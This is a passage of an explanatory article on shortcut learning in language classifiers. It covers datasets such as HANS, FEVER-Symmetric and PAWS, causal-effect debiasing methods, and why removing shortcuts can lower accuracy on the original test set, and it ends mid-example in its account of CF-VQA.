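# Counterfactual and causal-effect methods for removing shortcuts from language models, and their cost in accuracy on the original test set

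## Shortcuts in training data and the datasets that expose them

Language models that classify text learn from examples labelled with the correct answer. A *shortcut* is a feature of the input that predicts the label in those examples but does not determine it. For instance, word overlap between two sentences often predicts that the second follows from the first, although sentences with the same words can mean different things. A model that has learned a shortcut does well where the shortcut still predicts the label and badly elsewhere.

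Researchers therefore report scores on two datasets. The *original test set*, also called the in-distribution test set, is held-out data from the same source as the training data and contains the same shortcuts. A *probing dataset*, or challenge set, contains examples on which relying on a given shortcut produces wrong answers. Debiasing methods try to stop a model (the *main model*) from relying on the shortcut. Some of these methods use causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from correlations. They treat the shortcut as a cause whose effect on the output can be measured and removed.

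### How crowd workers' habits become shortcuts

Much of this research uses natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either.

The usual training set is MultiNLI, or MNLI, which has 433,000 sentence pairs and is described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). Its premises come from ten genres of American English, including government documents, telephone calls and fiction. For each premise, a paid crowd worker wrote three hypotheses: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. Four more workers then relabelled every development and test pair, and the majority vote became the official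 label. The training data covers only five of the genres. The "matched" test set covers the same five and best fits the definition of an original test set. The "mismatched" test set covers the other five, but workers wrote its hypotheses using the same procedure.

The labels are fairly reliable, since individual workers agreed with the official label 88.7% of the time. The shortcuts come from how people write when they must quickly produce three sentences per premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) use the term *annotation artifacts* for patterns that an annotation task's set-up leaves in the data. They studied MNLI and its predecessor SNLI, whose premises are image captions. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis makes the number vaguer ("at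 least three people"), the neutral one adds a purpose (she wants to provide for her family), and the contradiction inserts "not".

To find such habits across a whole dataset, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

The value is zero when word and label are independent and positive when they occur together more often than by chance. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction. SNLI's instructions probably contributed too. They illustrated entailment by turning two dogs in a field into animals outdoors, and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most closely tied to entailment in the dataset.

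The word-overlap shortcut has a similar origin, since annotators can easily write a true sentence by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradicting ones. MNLI shows a similar trend.

Together, these habits often make it possible to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, even though the task is to judge how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which counts words and word pairs, on only the hypotheses. It reached 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on matched MNLI, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most frequent label. The flaw is in the distribution rather than in any single example, because "no" appears in too many contradictions and too few entailments.

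Using language models instead of crowd workers to write the data does not remove these shortcuts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on model-written data. These classifiers transfer better from one model-written dataset to another than to SNLI, which suggests that different language models produce similar patterns that differ from those of crowd workers.

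### Four probing datasets

**HANS.** McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three rules of thumb that a model might pick up from MNLI. Each rule predicts entailment, and each fails on the example beside it:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors".
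- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase in its parse tree. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

MNLI's training set favors these rules. It has 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, only the premise contains a negation, so a model could classify them with a second shortcut based on negation and keep the first. McCoy and colleagues built HANS from ten sentence templates per rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailments. They chose vocabulary in which any noun could plausibly act on any other, so a model cannot find the answer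 by judging how plausible the hypothesis is. HANS merges neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment", so chance accuracy is 50%.

Gururangan and colleagues built **MNLI-hard** by running their hypothesis-only classifier over the MNLI test sets and keeping the pairs it got wrong. The subset has the variety of MNLI text, which HANS lacks, but it still contains artifacts. For example, removing contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word correlated with the other two labels.

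**FEVER-Symmetric.** In fact verification, a model decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. FEVER is a large training set for this task. Annotators made many of its false claims by altering other claims, often by adding a negation, and 83% of the uses of "did not" in the training claims occur in claims labeled "refutes". In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that a classifier given only the claim scored 61.7%, against 33.3% for guessing.

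To fix this, they wrote a second pair stating the opposite for each test pair. For example, one original claim says that Aristotle spent time in Athens, and its evidence states that he joined Plato's Academy there. The new claim says that he did not visit Athens, and the new evidence states that he never went. Both pairs are labeled "supports". Swapping the evidence between them gives two more pairs, both labeled "refutes". Each claim then occurs once with each label, so no phrase in a claim predicts the label. They expanded 239 original pairs to 956 this way.

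**PAWS.** Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora, each labeled as duplicate or not. Only roughly 1,000 pairs share all their words, and just 20% of those are not paraphrases, so a model trained on QQP learns little about word order. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) supplies the missing cases, such as "flights from New York to Florida" paired with "flights from Florida to New York". A program swaps words or names of the same grammatical type within a sentence and keeps the result if a language model rates it as fluent. Five people then judged each pair, and the final set includes only pairs on which at least four agreed.

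Swapping words mostly produces non-paraphrases, so for sentences from Wikipedia, Zhang and colleagues added pairs made by translating into German and back, which mostly produces paraphrases. The part they derived from QQP has 12,665 pairs, 31.3% of them paraphrases, and is used to probe models trained on QQP.

### First results, and larger models since

The early results concern BERT, a pretrained model that Google released in 2018. Users *fine-tune* it, meaning they train it further on a labelled dataset. The MNLI-hard figures below come from *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), and the other figures come from the papers that introduced the datasets.

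| Training data | BERT on original test data | BERT on probing dataset | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84% | HANS: 95–99% where the answer is entailment, 4–16% where it is not | McCoy and colleagues (2019) |
| MNLI | 84.6% (matched) | MNLI-hard: 76.8% (matched) | Utama and colleagues (2020) |
| FEVER | 86.2% (development set) | FEVER-Symmetric: 58.3% | Schuster and colleagues (2019) |
| QQP | 90.5% | PAWS: 33.5% | Zhang and colleagues (2019) |

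The HANS result became the best known. In 2019 BERT predicted "entailment" for nearly every example in HANS, and it scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI and averaged 76%, but unlike BERT they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%). BERT's 33.5% on PAWS is close to what a model would get by labeling every pair a paraphrase.

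Newer models have narrowed the gap on HANS without closing it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT again and got about 52% on HANS overall, while RoBERTa, a successor with more pretraining, got 74.5%. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (September 2026) reports on two models with many times BERT's parameters, fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.0% on matched MNLI and 39.2% on the HANS non-entailments, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 92.8% and 45.1%. The evaluation merges neutral and contradiction, so these MNLI scores are not directly comparable with BERT's 84%. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and their scores are evidence about the effect of fine-tuning on such data. They don't establish how the largest models perform when simply asked the question.

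### Causal vocabulary

A *causal graph* shows variables as nodes and possible causes as arrows. Where there is no arrow from one variable to another, the graph asserts that the first does not directly cause the second. Udomcharoenchaikit, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference*, use a graph with three nodes:

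> shortcut → text → prediction
>
> shortcut → prediction

The first line runs from an annotator's habit, such as reusing the premise's words for entailments, through the text to the model's prediction. The habit shapes the text, and the model makes its prediction from the text. The text is therefore a *mediator*, a variable on the path between a cause and its effect. The shortcut's effect through the text is its indirect effect, and its effect along the second line is its direct effect. Because the main model receives only text, the second line represents what a *shortcut-only model*, a weak classifier with access only to the shortcut features, would predict.

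The shortcut in this graph has arrows into both the text and the prediction. A variable that influences two others is a *confounder*, and it makes them correlate beyond any effect that one has on the other. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) give a medical example in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*. A classifier learns to diagnose a condition from patient records written at several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how staff format records, so formatting predicts the diagnosis in the training data. Accuracy falls at a new hospital because formatting no longer predicts the diagnosis there.

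An *intervention* sets one variable by hand and leaves unchanged whatever does not depend on it, as when someone rewrites a medical record in another hospital's style but keeps the diagnosis. A *counterfactual* is the outcome the same case would have had under an intervention. Nobody can observe one patient both with and without a drug, but one can run a trained model on both versions of a text and compare the outputs. The hard part is writing the second version without changing anything else.

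Feder and colleagues distinguish two tests that compare a model's predictions before and after a text is edited. An invariance test uses a *shortcut-changing edit*, which alters the shortcut but keeps the correct label, so the prediction should not change. A sensitivity test uses a *label-changing edit*, a minimal rewrite that alters the correct label, so the prediction should change to match. A model that relied only on shortcuts would fail the sensitivity test, because the shortcuts are the same in both versions.

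### Why a correlation in the data is not proof of use

A classifier that sees only MNLI hypotheses reaches 53.9% accuracy, so the hypotheses contain a cue to the label. That classifier has nothing else to learn from, though, and a model that also sees the premise may not use the cue. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took examples that a partial-input model had labelled correctly, edited the context it had not seen so that the correct label changed, and gave the full edited input to RoBERTa. RoBERTa could still use the context, even against a strong cue in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and finds that some full-input models do rely on the partial input, depending on the task and the data.

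Individual features vary just as much. Ravuru and Srivastava selected ten surface features that correlate with a label in MNLI, had a language model edit each feature out of examples while keeping the correct label, and measured how the prediction changed. By this test, BERT used nine of the ten features and RoBERTa used six. One feature combines "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It multiplies the odds of its associated label by about ten in the data, but neither model used it, so a debiasing method that targeted it would have nothing to remove.

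### What happens to the two scores

When a model uses a shortcut, removing it should raise the score on the probing dataset. The effect on the original test set is harder to predict, and results vary across the papers that introduced these datasets. Schuster and colleagues gave extra weight to FEVER training examples in which a give-away phrase occurs with an unexpected label. BERT gained 3.3 points on the symmetric pairs and lost 1.6 on the development set. Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to BERT's training data. Its PAWS score rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, and its QQP score stayed at 90.5%. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI. BERT's MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%, but the accuracy of an older model that ignores word order fell from 72.4% to 66.0% with the same added pairs.

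Schuster and colleagues attribute their drop in accuracy to the data. The development set has the same bias as the training set, so a model that stops using the shortcut also loses correct answers. Utama and colleagues, writing about the debiasing methods of 2019, blame the methods, which weaken the training signal from every example that a shortcut could solve. They add that a model that had learned the task better should keep the answers it already had right, and that a drop may mean it has only become biased in another direction. A better method could avoid the drop if the methods cause it, but if the data does, removing a shortcut means losing some accuracy on the original test set.

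## Why removing a shortcut can lower accuracy on the original test set

A drop in accuracy can come from the data or from the debiasing method, depending on how well the shortcut predicts the label and how the method changes the model. A small example with invented numbers shows the difference between the two cases.

### A worked example

Suppose a model must answer yes or no, and each answer is correct for half of the examples. Every text contains a real signal, such as the meaning of its two sentences, that matches the correct label 80% of the time, and a shortcut that matches it 90% of the time. The signal and the shortcut are independent given the label, so among examples with the same label, the shortcut is right equally often whether or not the signal is. Multiplying the probabilities gives the shares in the table below. The last column repeats the calculation for a weaker shortcut.

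| Share of all examples | Shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time | Shortcut agrees 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and shortcut both right | 72% | 56% |
| Only the signal right | 8% | 24% |
| Only the shortcut right | 18% | 14% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 6% |

The choice of predictor affects accuracy only where the signal and the shortcut conflict. When the shortcut matches the label in 90% of examples, the shortcut alone is right in 18% of all examples and the signal alone in 8%. The best predictor therefore follows the shortcut in every conflict and scores 72 + 18 = 90%, while a predictor that uses only the signal scores 72 + 8 = 80%. Removing the shortcut lowers accuracy by ten points, and better training cannot recover them because 80% is the highest accuracy this signal allows.

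The shortcut's ten-point advantage lasts only as long as its link to the label. If the shortcut agrees with the label in only 10% of examples, the predictor that follows the shortcut scores 10%, while the one that follows the signal still scores 80%. The second is a *shortcut-invariant predictor*, which *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) defines as a predictor whose expected error stays the same however the link between shortcut and label changes. The best such predictor estimates the probability of the label from the label-relevant content alone.

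If the shortcut matches the label in 70% of examples, the two cues conflict with the signal right in 24% of examples and with the shortcut right in 14%. The best predictor on the original data therefore already follows the signal, and removing the shortcut leaves its accuracy at 80%. With the shortcut, the predictor can give its answer a probability of 90% when the cues agree and 63% when they conflict, but without it the probability is always 80%. This raises the average logarithmic loss, which depends on the probability given to the correct label, from 0.45 to 0.50.

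Both cases follow from a formula that Matton and colleagues prove for a shortcut and a signal that are independent given the label:

log-odds(yes, given the text) = log-odds(yes, given the signal) + λ(s)

λ(s) = log [ P(s | yes) / P(s | no) ]

Here s is the value of the shortcut. In the example, the signal adds or subtracts log 4, about 1.39. The shortcut adds or subtracts log 9, about 2.20, at 90% agreement, and about 0.85 at 70% agreement. Removing the shortcut changes an answer only when the shortcut's term has the opposite sign from the signal's term and is larger in magnitude.

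In real text the signal is clearer in some examples than in others, which makes even a weak shortcut useful. Suppose that the signal is 95% reliable in half of the examples and 65% reliable in the rest, for an average of 80%. In the less clear half, a shortcut that is 70% reliable is right more often than the signal when the two disagree. The best predictor follows the shortcut in those cases and scores 82.5% overall, so removing the shortcut lowers accuracy by 2.5 points.

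*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) contains a similar case with images. Its Colored MNIST dataset shows handwritten digits in red or green, with a random quarter of the labels flipped, so a model that relies only on the digit's shape can score at most 75%. A model trained in the standard way relied mainly on color. It scored well on the training data but below chance on test data where the link between color and label was reversed. A model trained on gray copies of the images scored about 73% on both sets.

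Recent language models show the same pattern. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six open-weight models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on two tasks with a planted shortcut. In the first, the model graded a solution to a math problem, and the input ended with a user's opinion of it. The user called 95% of the incorrect solutions incorrect, but only 5% of the correct ones. In the second, the model decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and 95% of the attorneys but only 5% of the paralegals were men. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models on balanced data, in which the shortcut did not predict the label. The scores below are averages of AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

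| Task | Fine-tuning data | Test data with the same link | Test data with the link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math grading | With shortcut | 0.964 | 0.077 |
| Math grading | Balanced | 0.786 | 0.791 |
| Occupation | With shortcut | 0.992 | 0.378 |
| Occupation | Balanced | 0.956 | 0.945 |

The models trained on balanced data score almost the same on both test sets, as a shortcut-invariant predictor should. On the original test set, they lose 0.178 in accuracy on math grading but only 0.036 on occupation prediction. The loss is larger in math grading because these models grade solutions poorly without the hint, while the biographies contain a strong signal of occupation.

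### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a stricter definition that applies to single texts rather than to average error. Let Z be a property that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have read if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

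f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check counterfactual invariance on them directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived conditions that every counterfactually invariant predictor must meet and that can be tested on ordinary data. Which condition applies depends on the causal structure of the data.

In some tasks the label causes the text. For example, a film reviewer decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it. Similarly, each MNLI crowd worker received a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it. In such data, the predictions must be independent of the shortcut *among examples with the same label*.

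In other tasks the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful. Suppose the prediction should not depend on a review's sentiment, but sentiment and votes are linked because book reviewers are more positive and book buyers vote "helpful" more readily. The predictions must then be independent of sentiment across all examples. If the link comes instead from how the examples were selected, and sentiment does not affect the votes, the predictions must again be independent of sentiment among examples with the same label.

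Training can encourage either condition by penalizing differences between the model's predictions on examples with and without the shortcut, either overall or within each label.

The choice of penalty matters in the worked example, where the label determines both the signal and the shortcut. A predictor that uses only the signal predicts yes for 74% of the examples in which the shortcut points to yes and for 26% of the others, because both cues track the label. Among examples whose correct label is yes, it predicts yes for 80% regardless of the shortcut. The overall penalty therefore applies to this predictor, but the same-label penalty does not. A model can avoid the overall penalty only by relying less on the signal or using the shortcut in reverse.

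Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT. They first took product reviews in which the label causes the text and planted a shortcut by altering the words "the" and "a". Either penalty could make the predictions stable when the planted words changed, but the overall penalty did so only when accuracy on the original distribution was very low. On unaltered reviews where the label also causes the text, the overall penalty made the model *more* sensitive to changes in sentiment words.

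They also tested the penalties on MNLI, where negation words were the shortcut, and measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut value where the model does worst. The same-label penalty raised worst-group accuracy substantially but slightly lowered overall accuracy. The overall penalty did not improve on ordinary training.

Counterfactual invariance can also rule out useful features. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, and the detail makes the review more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is counterfactually invariant to sentiment must ignore this detail because it depends on sentiment, even though it is useful in every dataset. Veitch and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the best counterfactually invariant predictor does not always have the best worst-case performance.

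### Irrelevant features and necessary features

Many of the best-known shortcuts in language data have a real effect on the label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe a feature's effect with two probabilities:

- *Probability of necessity*: among examples that have the feature and the label, how likely is the label to change if something else replaces the feature?
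- *Probability of sufficiency*: among examples that have neither, how likely is the label to appear if someone adds the feature?

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. Replacing "Spielberg" does not change whether the review is positive, so the name is irrelevant and a model should ignore it. Negation, by contrast, is necessary for the label in some examples, though not sufficient. Given the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, and removing "not" makes it no longer one. But adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis does not reliably produce a contradiction.

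A model must also use word overlap to predict entailment. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The actor paid the guard", which replaces a shared word with a new one. A model that ignored both negation and overlap could not do the task. Debiasing should stop a model from treating either one as enough to determine the label.

Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of removing an irrelevant feature and a necessary one. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to some MNLI hypotheses so that it predicted the neutral label. The necessary feature was word overlap. For each feature, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on data in which it no longer predicted the label, then repeatedly removed the directions in the model's internal representation from which a linear classifier could predict that feature. Removing "!!" had little effect on task accuracy,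 but removing overlap caused a large drop on the examples they examined, which had a minority combination of label and feature, such as high overlap without entailment.

One explanation for the drop is that models use features in combination. A model needs to represent "not good" as a unit, and anything that erases "not" also erases that unit. The same explanation accounts for a result about models trained to resist the overlap shortcut. Overlap was at least as easy to read from their representations as before, because a model that handles overlap correctly still has to represent it.

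Rebalancing also has limits when the feature is necessary. Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels within high-overlap and low-overlap examples, then trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. Models trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. Low-overlap entailments often require knowledge of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold, and models can learn little of it from high-overlap examples. When the same test used "!!" instead of overlap, accuracy was similar across groups.

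Making a feature uninformative in the data is a different aim from making a model ignore it. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) formalizes this distinction, and Joshi and colleagues note that neither aim guarantees the other.

### Three sources of loss

Accuracy on the original test set can fall because the model loses useful information, because it learns from too little of the training data, or because the method over-corrects.

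**Removing a shortcut can discard useful information.** This causes the ten-point loss in the worked example. The loss is unavoidable when the shortcut predicts the label better than the signal does and the predictor must ignore the shortcut. Its size depends on the model. If a better model could extract a signal that is right 90% of the time, the signal would be as accurate as the shortcut, and removing the shortcut would not lower accuracy. The loss is also avoidable when a method discards information it did not need to remove, as when it erases negation altogether or applies the wrong independence penalty.

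*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes the trade-off as a conflict between accuracy on the original distribution and robustness. A model maximizes that accuracy by using every predictive correlation, but to be robust it must ignore correlations that change in other distributions. The paper proposes judging models by their accuracy under interventions, which gives a reason to accept a lower score on the original test set but does not raise it.

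Utama and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to training signal that the methods throw away. Product of experts gives little weight to examples that a shortcut-only model already solves. They examined a model trained this way and found that its lost MNLI accuracy came largely from these examples. Adding the shortcut-only model's predictions back restored the accuracy on MNLI but also brought back the poor score on HANS.

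This loss is partly avoidable. Utama and colleagues propose a method that keeps every example in training and lowers the model's confidence where the shortcut is strong. It raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1% without lowering its MNLI accuracy, much like the 70% case in the worked example, where only confidence changes. On QQP, however, every method they tried lowered accuracy on the original data. Almost 80% of QQP's training examples can be classified correctly from overlap features alone, and the shortcut-only model was both correct and more than 80% confident on 53% of them. On MNLI it was that confident on only 12%. Utama and colleagues conclude that QQP has too few examples without the shortcut to learn from.

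A method can **over-correct**, making the model answer against the shortcut instead of ignoring it. In the worked example, a predictor that always answers against the shortcut scores 90% when the shortcut agrees with the label in only 10% of examples, which is better than the shortcut-invariant predictor, but it scores 10% on the original test set. It would also score well on a probing dataset that contains only misleading examples.

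Results on PAWS show signs of overcorrection. With product of experts, BERT improved greatly on the non-paraphrases, but its accuracy on the paraphrases fell from 96.9% to 71.0%. In an extreme case, Veitch and colleagues made the independence penalty too strong in their MNLI experiments, and the model gave the same answer to every input, which made it perfectly invariant but left it with a worst-group accuracy of zero.

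*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) tests a method that injects noise during training to make an image classifier insensitive to shortcuts. On colored digits whose color did not predict the label, the method scored 69% on the original distribution, compared with 74% for standard training. There was no shortcut information to lose, so the method itself caused the five-point drop. That loss is worth accepting only if the shortcut exists. When color matched the label in every training example, standard training scored 0% on test data where that link no longer held, while the new method stayed above 70%.

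Evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama 3.2 11B Vision and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, on image questions with misleading cues. As the training set included more kinds of cue, both models improved on kinds they had not seen but got worse on ordinary questions. This looks like over-correction, but the models could also have been using shortcuts to answer the ordinary questions, as the paper suggests. In that case, some of the accuracy loss came from no longer using those shortcuts.

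Over-correction is avoidable in principle, since a predictor that ignores the shortcut is more accurate on the original test set than one that uses it in reverse. In practice, avoiding it means choosing the strength of the correction using other examples as well as misleading ones.

### Losses that depend on the amount of training data

The worked example assumes that the model knows the true probabilities. A real model estimates them from a limited sample, so a shortcut can be useful even if it adds no information to the full signal.

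Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this with a small regression problem. The correct output is 2a + 2b, where a and b are real features, and the shortcut equals a + αb for some number α. The only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so the shortcut is 1 and the output is 2. Many sets of weights fit this example. Khani and Liang assume that training selects the set with the smallest sum of squares, as theorists have found gradient descent tends to do.

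Without the shortcut, the model puts a weight of 2 on a and 0 on b. With it, the model puts a weight of 1 on both a and the shortcut, because these weights have a smaller sum of squares. Its prediction is then a + (a + αb), or 2a + αb. If α is 2, this prediction is exactly right, and removing the shortcut makes the model wrong whenever b is not zero. If α is −2, removing the shortcut makes the model more accurate. The training data contain no information about b, so the model's weight on b comes only from the shortcut.

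It follows that balancing the data does not settle the matter. Khani and Liang prove that the relationship between shortcut and label, even perfect independence, cannot by itself guarantee that removal lowers the error. They then removed a shortcut from three small training sets of 500 to 1,000 labeled examples:

| Task | Shortcut | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy without it | Without it, after self-training |
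|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the left of two digits | The right digit | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Detect lipstick in celebrity photos | Earrings | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Detect toxic comments | Identity terms such as "gay" | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

Accuracy changed more within some groups than it did on average. In the photos, it rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings but no lipstick, and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both. Removing one shortcut can also increase reliance on another. A model that could no longer use hair color as a cue for lipstick became more sensitive to earrings.

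Much of this loss is avoidable. In the digit task, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew. In self-training, shown in the last column, the model with the shortcut labels unlabeled examples, and a model without access to the shortcut learns from those labels. This recovered the whole loss for digits and about half of it for comments. Khani and Liang consider part of the comment loss unavoidable, because some comments are toxic about one group and harmless about another, which makes the identity term a necessary feature.

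In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a more general trade-off for ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights. In their model, the label depends only on the real feature, and the shortcut is correlated with that feature. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they replace the real feature with an unrelated one and check whether the output still varies with the original label. For example, they might keep the blue background of a boat picture, replace the boat with a truck, and see whether the output still leans toward "boat".

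Without a penalty on weights, the measured reliance on the shortcut is zero on average. A moderate penalty often improves predictions on the original distribution by reducing the effect of noise, but it also spreads weight onto correlated features, including the shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli show that at the penalty with the lowest error on the original distribution, reliance on the shortcut is still rising as the penalty grows. A model tuned for the original test set therefore relies on the shortcut to some extent. The proof covers linear regression on normally distributed data and extends to a simple kind of overparameterized model. Experiments on two image datasets agree with it.

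*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) complicates the usual advice to make shortcuts rarer in the training data. It trained models to predict whether the sum of a list of integers is odd or even, with the parity of the largest number as the shortcut. Raising the share of training examples in which the shortcut gave the right answer from 50% to 90% made sufficiently large models substantially more likely to learn the real rule. The proposed explanation is that error on the examples the shortcut solves quickly falls to nearly zero, so those examples stop influencing training and the harder ones drive further learning. This is one artificial task, and nobody has shown that the effect occurs in a dataset like MNLI.

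Even when the data are sufficient to identify the real signal, finding it may take too much computation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that compare several training datasets to find features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. The paper constructs problems in which an exhaustive search finds such a feature from a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm can do so unless a standard type of assumption about computational hardness is false. These are worst cases, so they do not show that removing the word-overlap shortcut in MNLI is hard.

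Zhou and colleagues also show that if the shortcut behaves identically in every environment, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the invariant feature. In one setting they analyze, doubling the difference between environments cuts the number of examples needed to about a quarter. A few datasets in which the shortcut behaves very differently can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. They recommend measuring that difference before attributing a failure to the algorithm.

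## Subtracting the shortcut's direct effect from the prediction

One family of debiasing methods corrects the model's output instead of changing the training data. At prediction time, these methods estimate how much the shortcut alone would shift the prediction and subtract that amount. Some need no retraining, so they also work on models that other people have trained.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

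Let X be a cause, M a mediator and Y the outcome. Write x for the value of X in the case at hand, and x* for a reference value that stands for the absence of the cause. M(x) is the value the mediator takes when X = x, and Y(x, m) is the outcome when X = x and M = m. Then:

> total effect: TE = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))
>
> natural direct effect: NDE = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*))
>
> total indirect effect: TIE = TE − NDE = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*))

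The total effect is the change in the outcome when the cause is introduced and all its consequences follow. The natural direct effect is the change when the cause is introduced but the mediator keeps the value it would have had without the cause. No one can observe the outcome under that combination, Y(x, M(x*)), so a method has to compute or assume it. Most subtraction methods pick the label with the largest total indirect effect (the total effect minus the natural direct effect), whereas a standard classifier picks the label with the highest probability.

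The indirect effect can also be defined as the *natural indirect effect*, NIE = Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)), which changes the mediator while the cause stays absent. The two definitions agree if the effects of the direct and indirect paths add, and differ if the paths interact. For example, suppose that Y = X + 2M + 3XM, that M always equals X, and that X changes from 0 to 1. The total effect is 6, the natural direct effect is 1, the total indirect effect is 5 and the natural indirect effect is 2. The two indirect effects differ by 3 because only the total indirect effect includes the term 3XM, which is nonzero only when both the cause and the mediator are present.

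All of these quantities depend on the reference value. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) distinguishes natural effects, which contrast two set values of the cause, from population intervention effects, which move each unit from its actual value to the reference. The debiasing methods resemble the second kind. They compare the real input with a state in which the input is absent, so they need a definition of "absent" for a neural network.

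### CF-VQA: separate branches for question and image

The method that later work on text copies comes from visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a question about an image. The question alone often gives the answer away. In the first version of the VQA dataset, always answering "tennis" to questions about sports was right about 40% of the time, and always answering "yes" to "Do you see a ..." was right about 90% of the time. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, treat the question's direct effect on the answer as the shortcut. The mediator is the knowledge that the model extracts from question and image together. Their method, CF-VQA, works as follows:

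1. **Branches.** Three networks score every candidate answer. One sees only the question (score z_q), one sees only the image (z_v), and one sees both (z_k).
2. **Fusion.** A function h combines the three scores. The version that did best on the probing dataset is h = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
3. **Absent input.** A network cannot process a missing image. When a branch's input is absent, a constant c replaces its score. The constant is the same for every answer, which amounts to a random guess.
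4. **Training.** The networks learn to give the correct answer a high fused score, and the question-only and image-only branches also learn to predict it by themselves. A separate loss adjusts only c, so that the answer probabilities based on the question alone are about as concentrated as the fused ones.
5. **Prediction.** The model computes TIE = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(z_q, c, c) for each answer and picks the largest.

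The choice of h matters a great deal. If h only added the scores, the last step would give

TIE = (z_q + z_v + z_k) − (z_q + 2c) = z_v + z_k − 2c.

Without the non-linear function log σ, the question score would cancel, and the constant would not affect which answer ranks first. The subtraction would then only drop the question branch after training, which needs no causal theory. Anything more it achieves comes from log σ.

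That function is almost flat for large positive inputs, so an answer that the question already makes likely has little left to gain from the image. Take the question "What color are the bananas?", with invented scores and c = 0:

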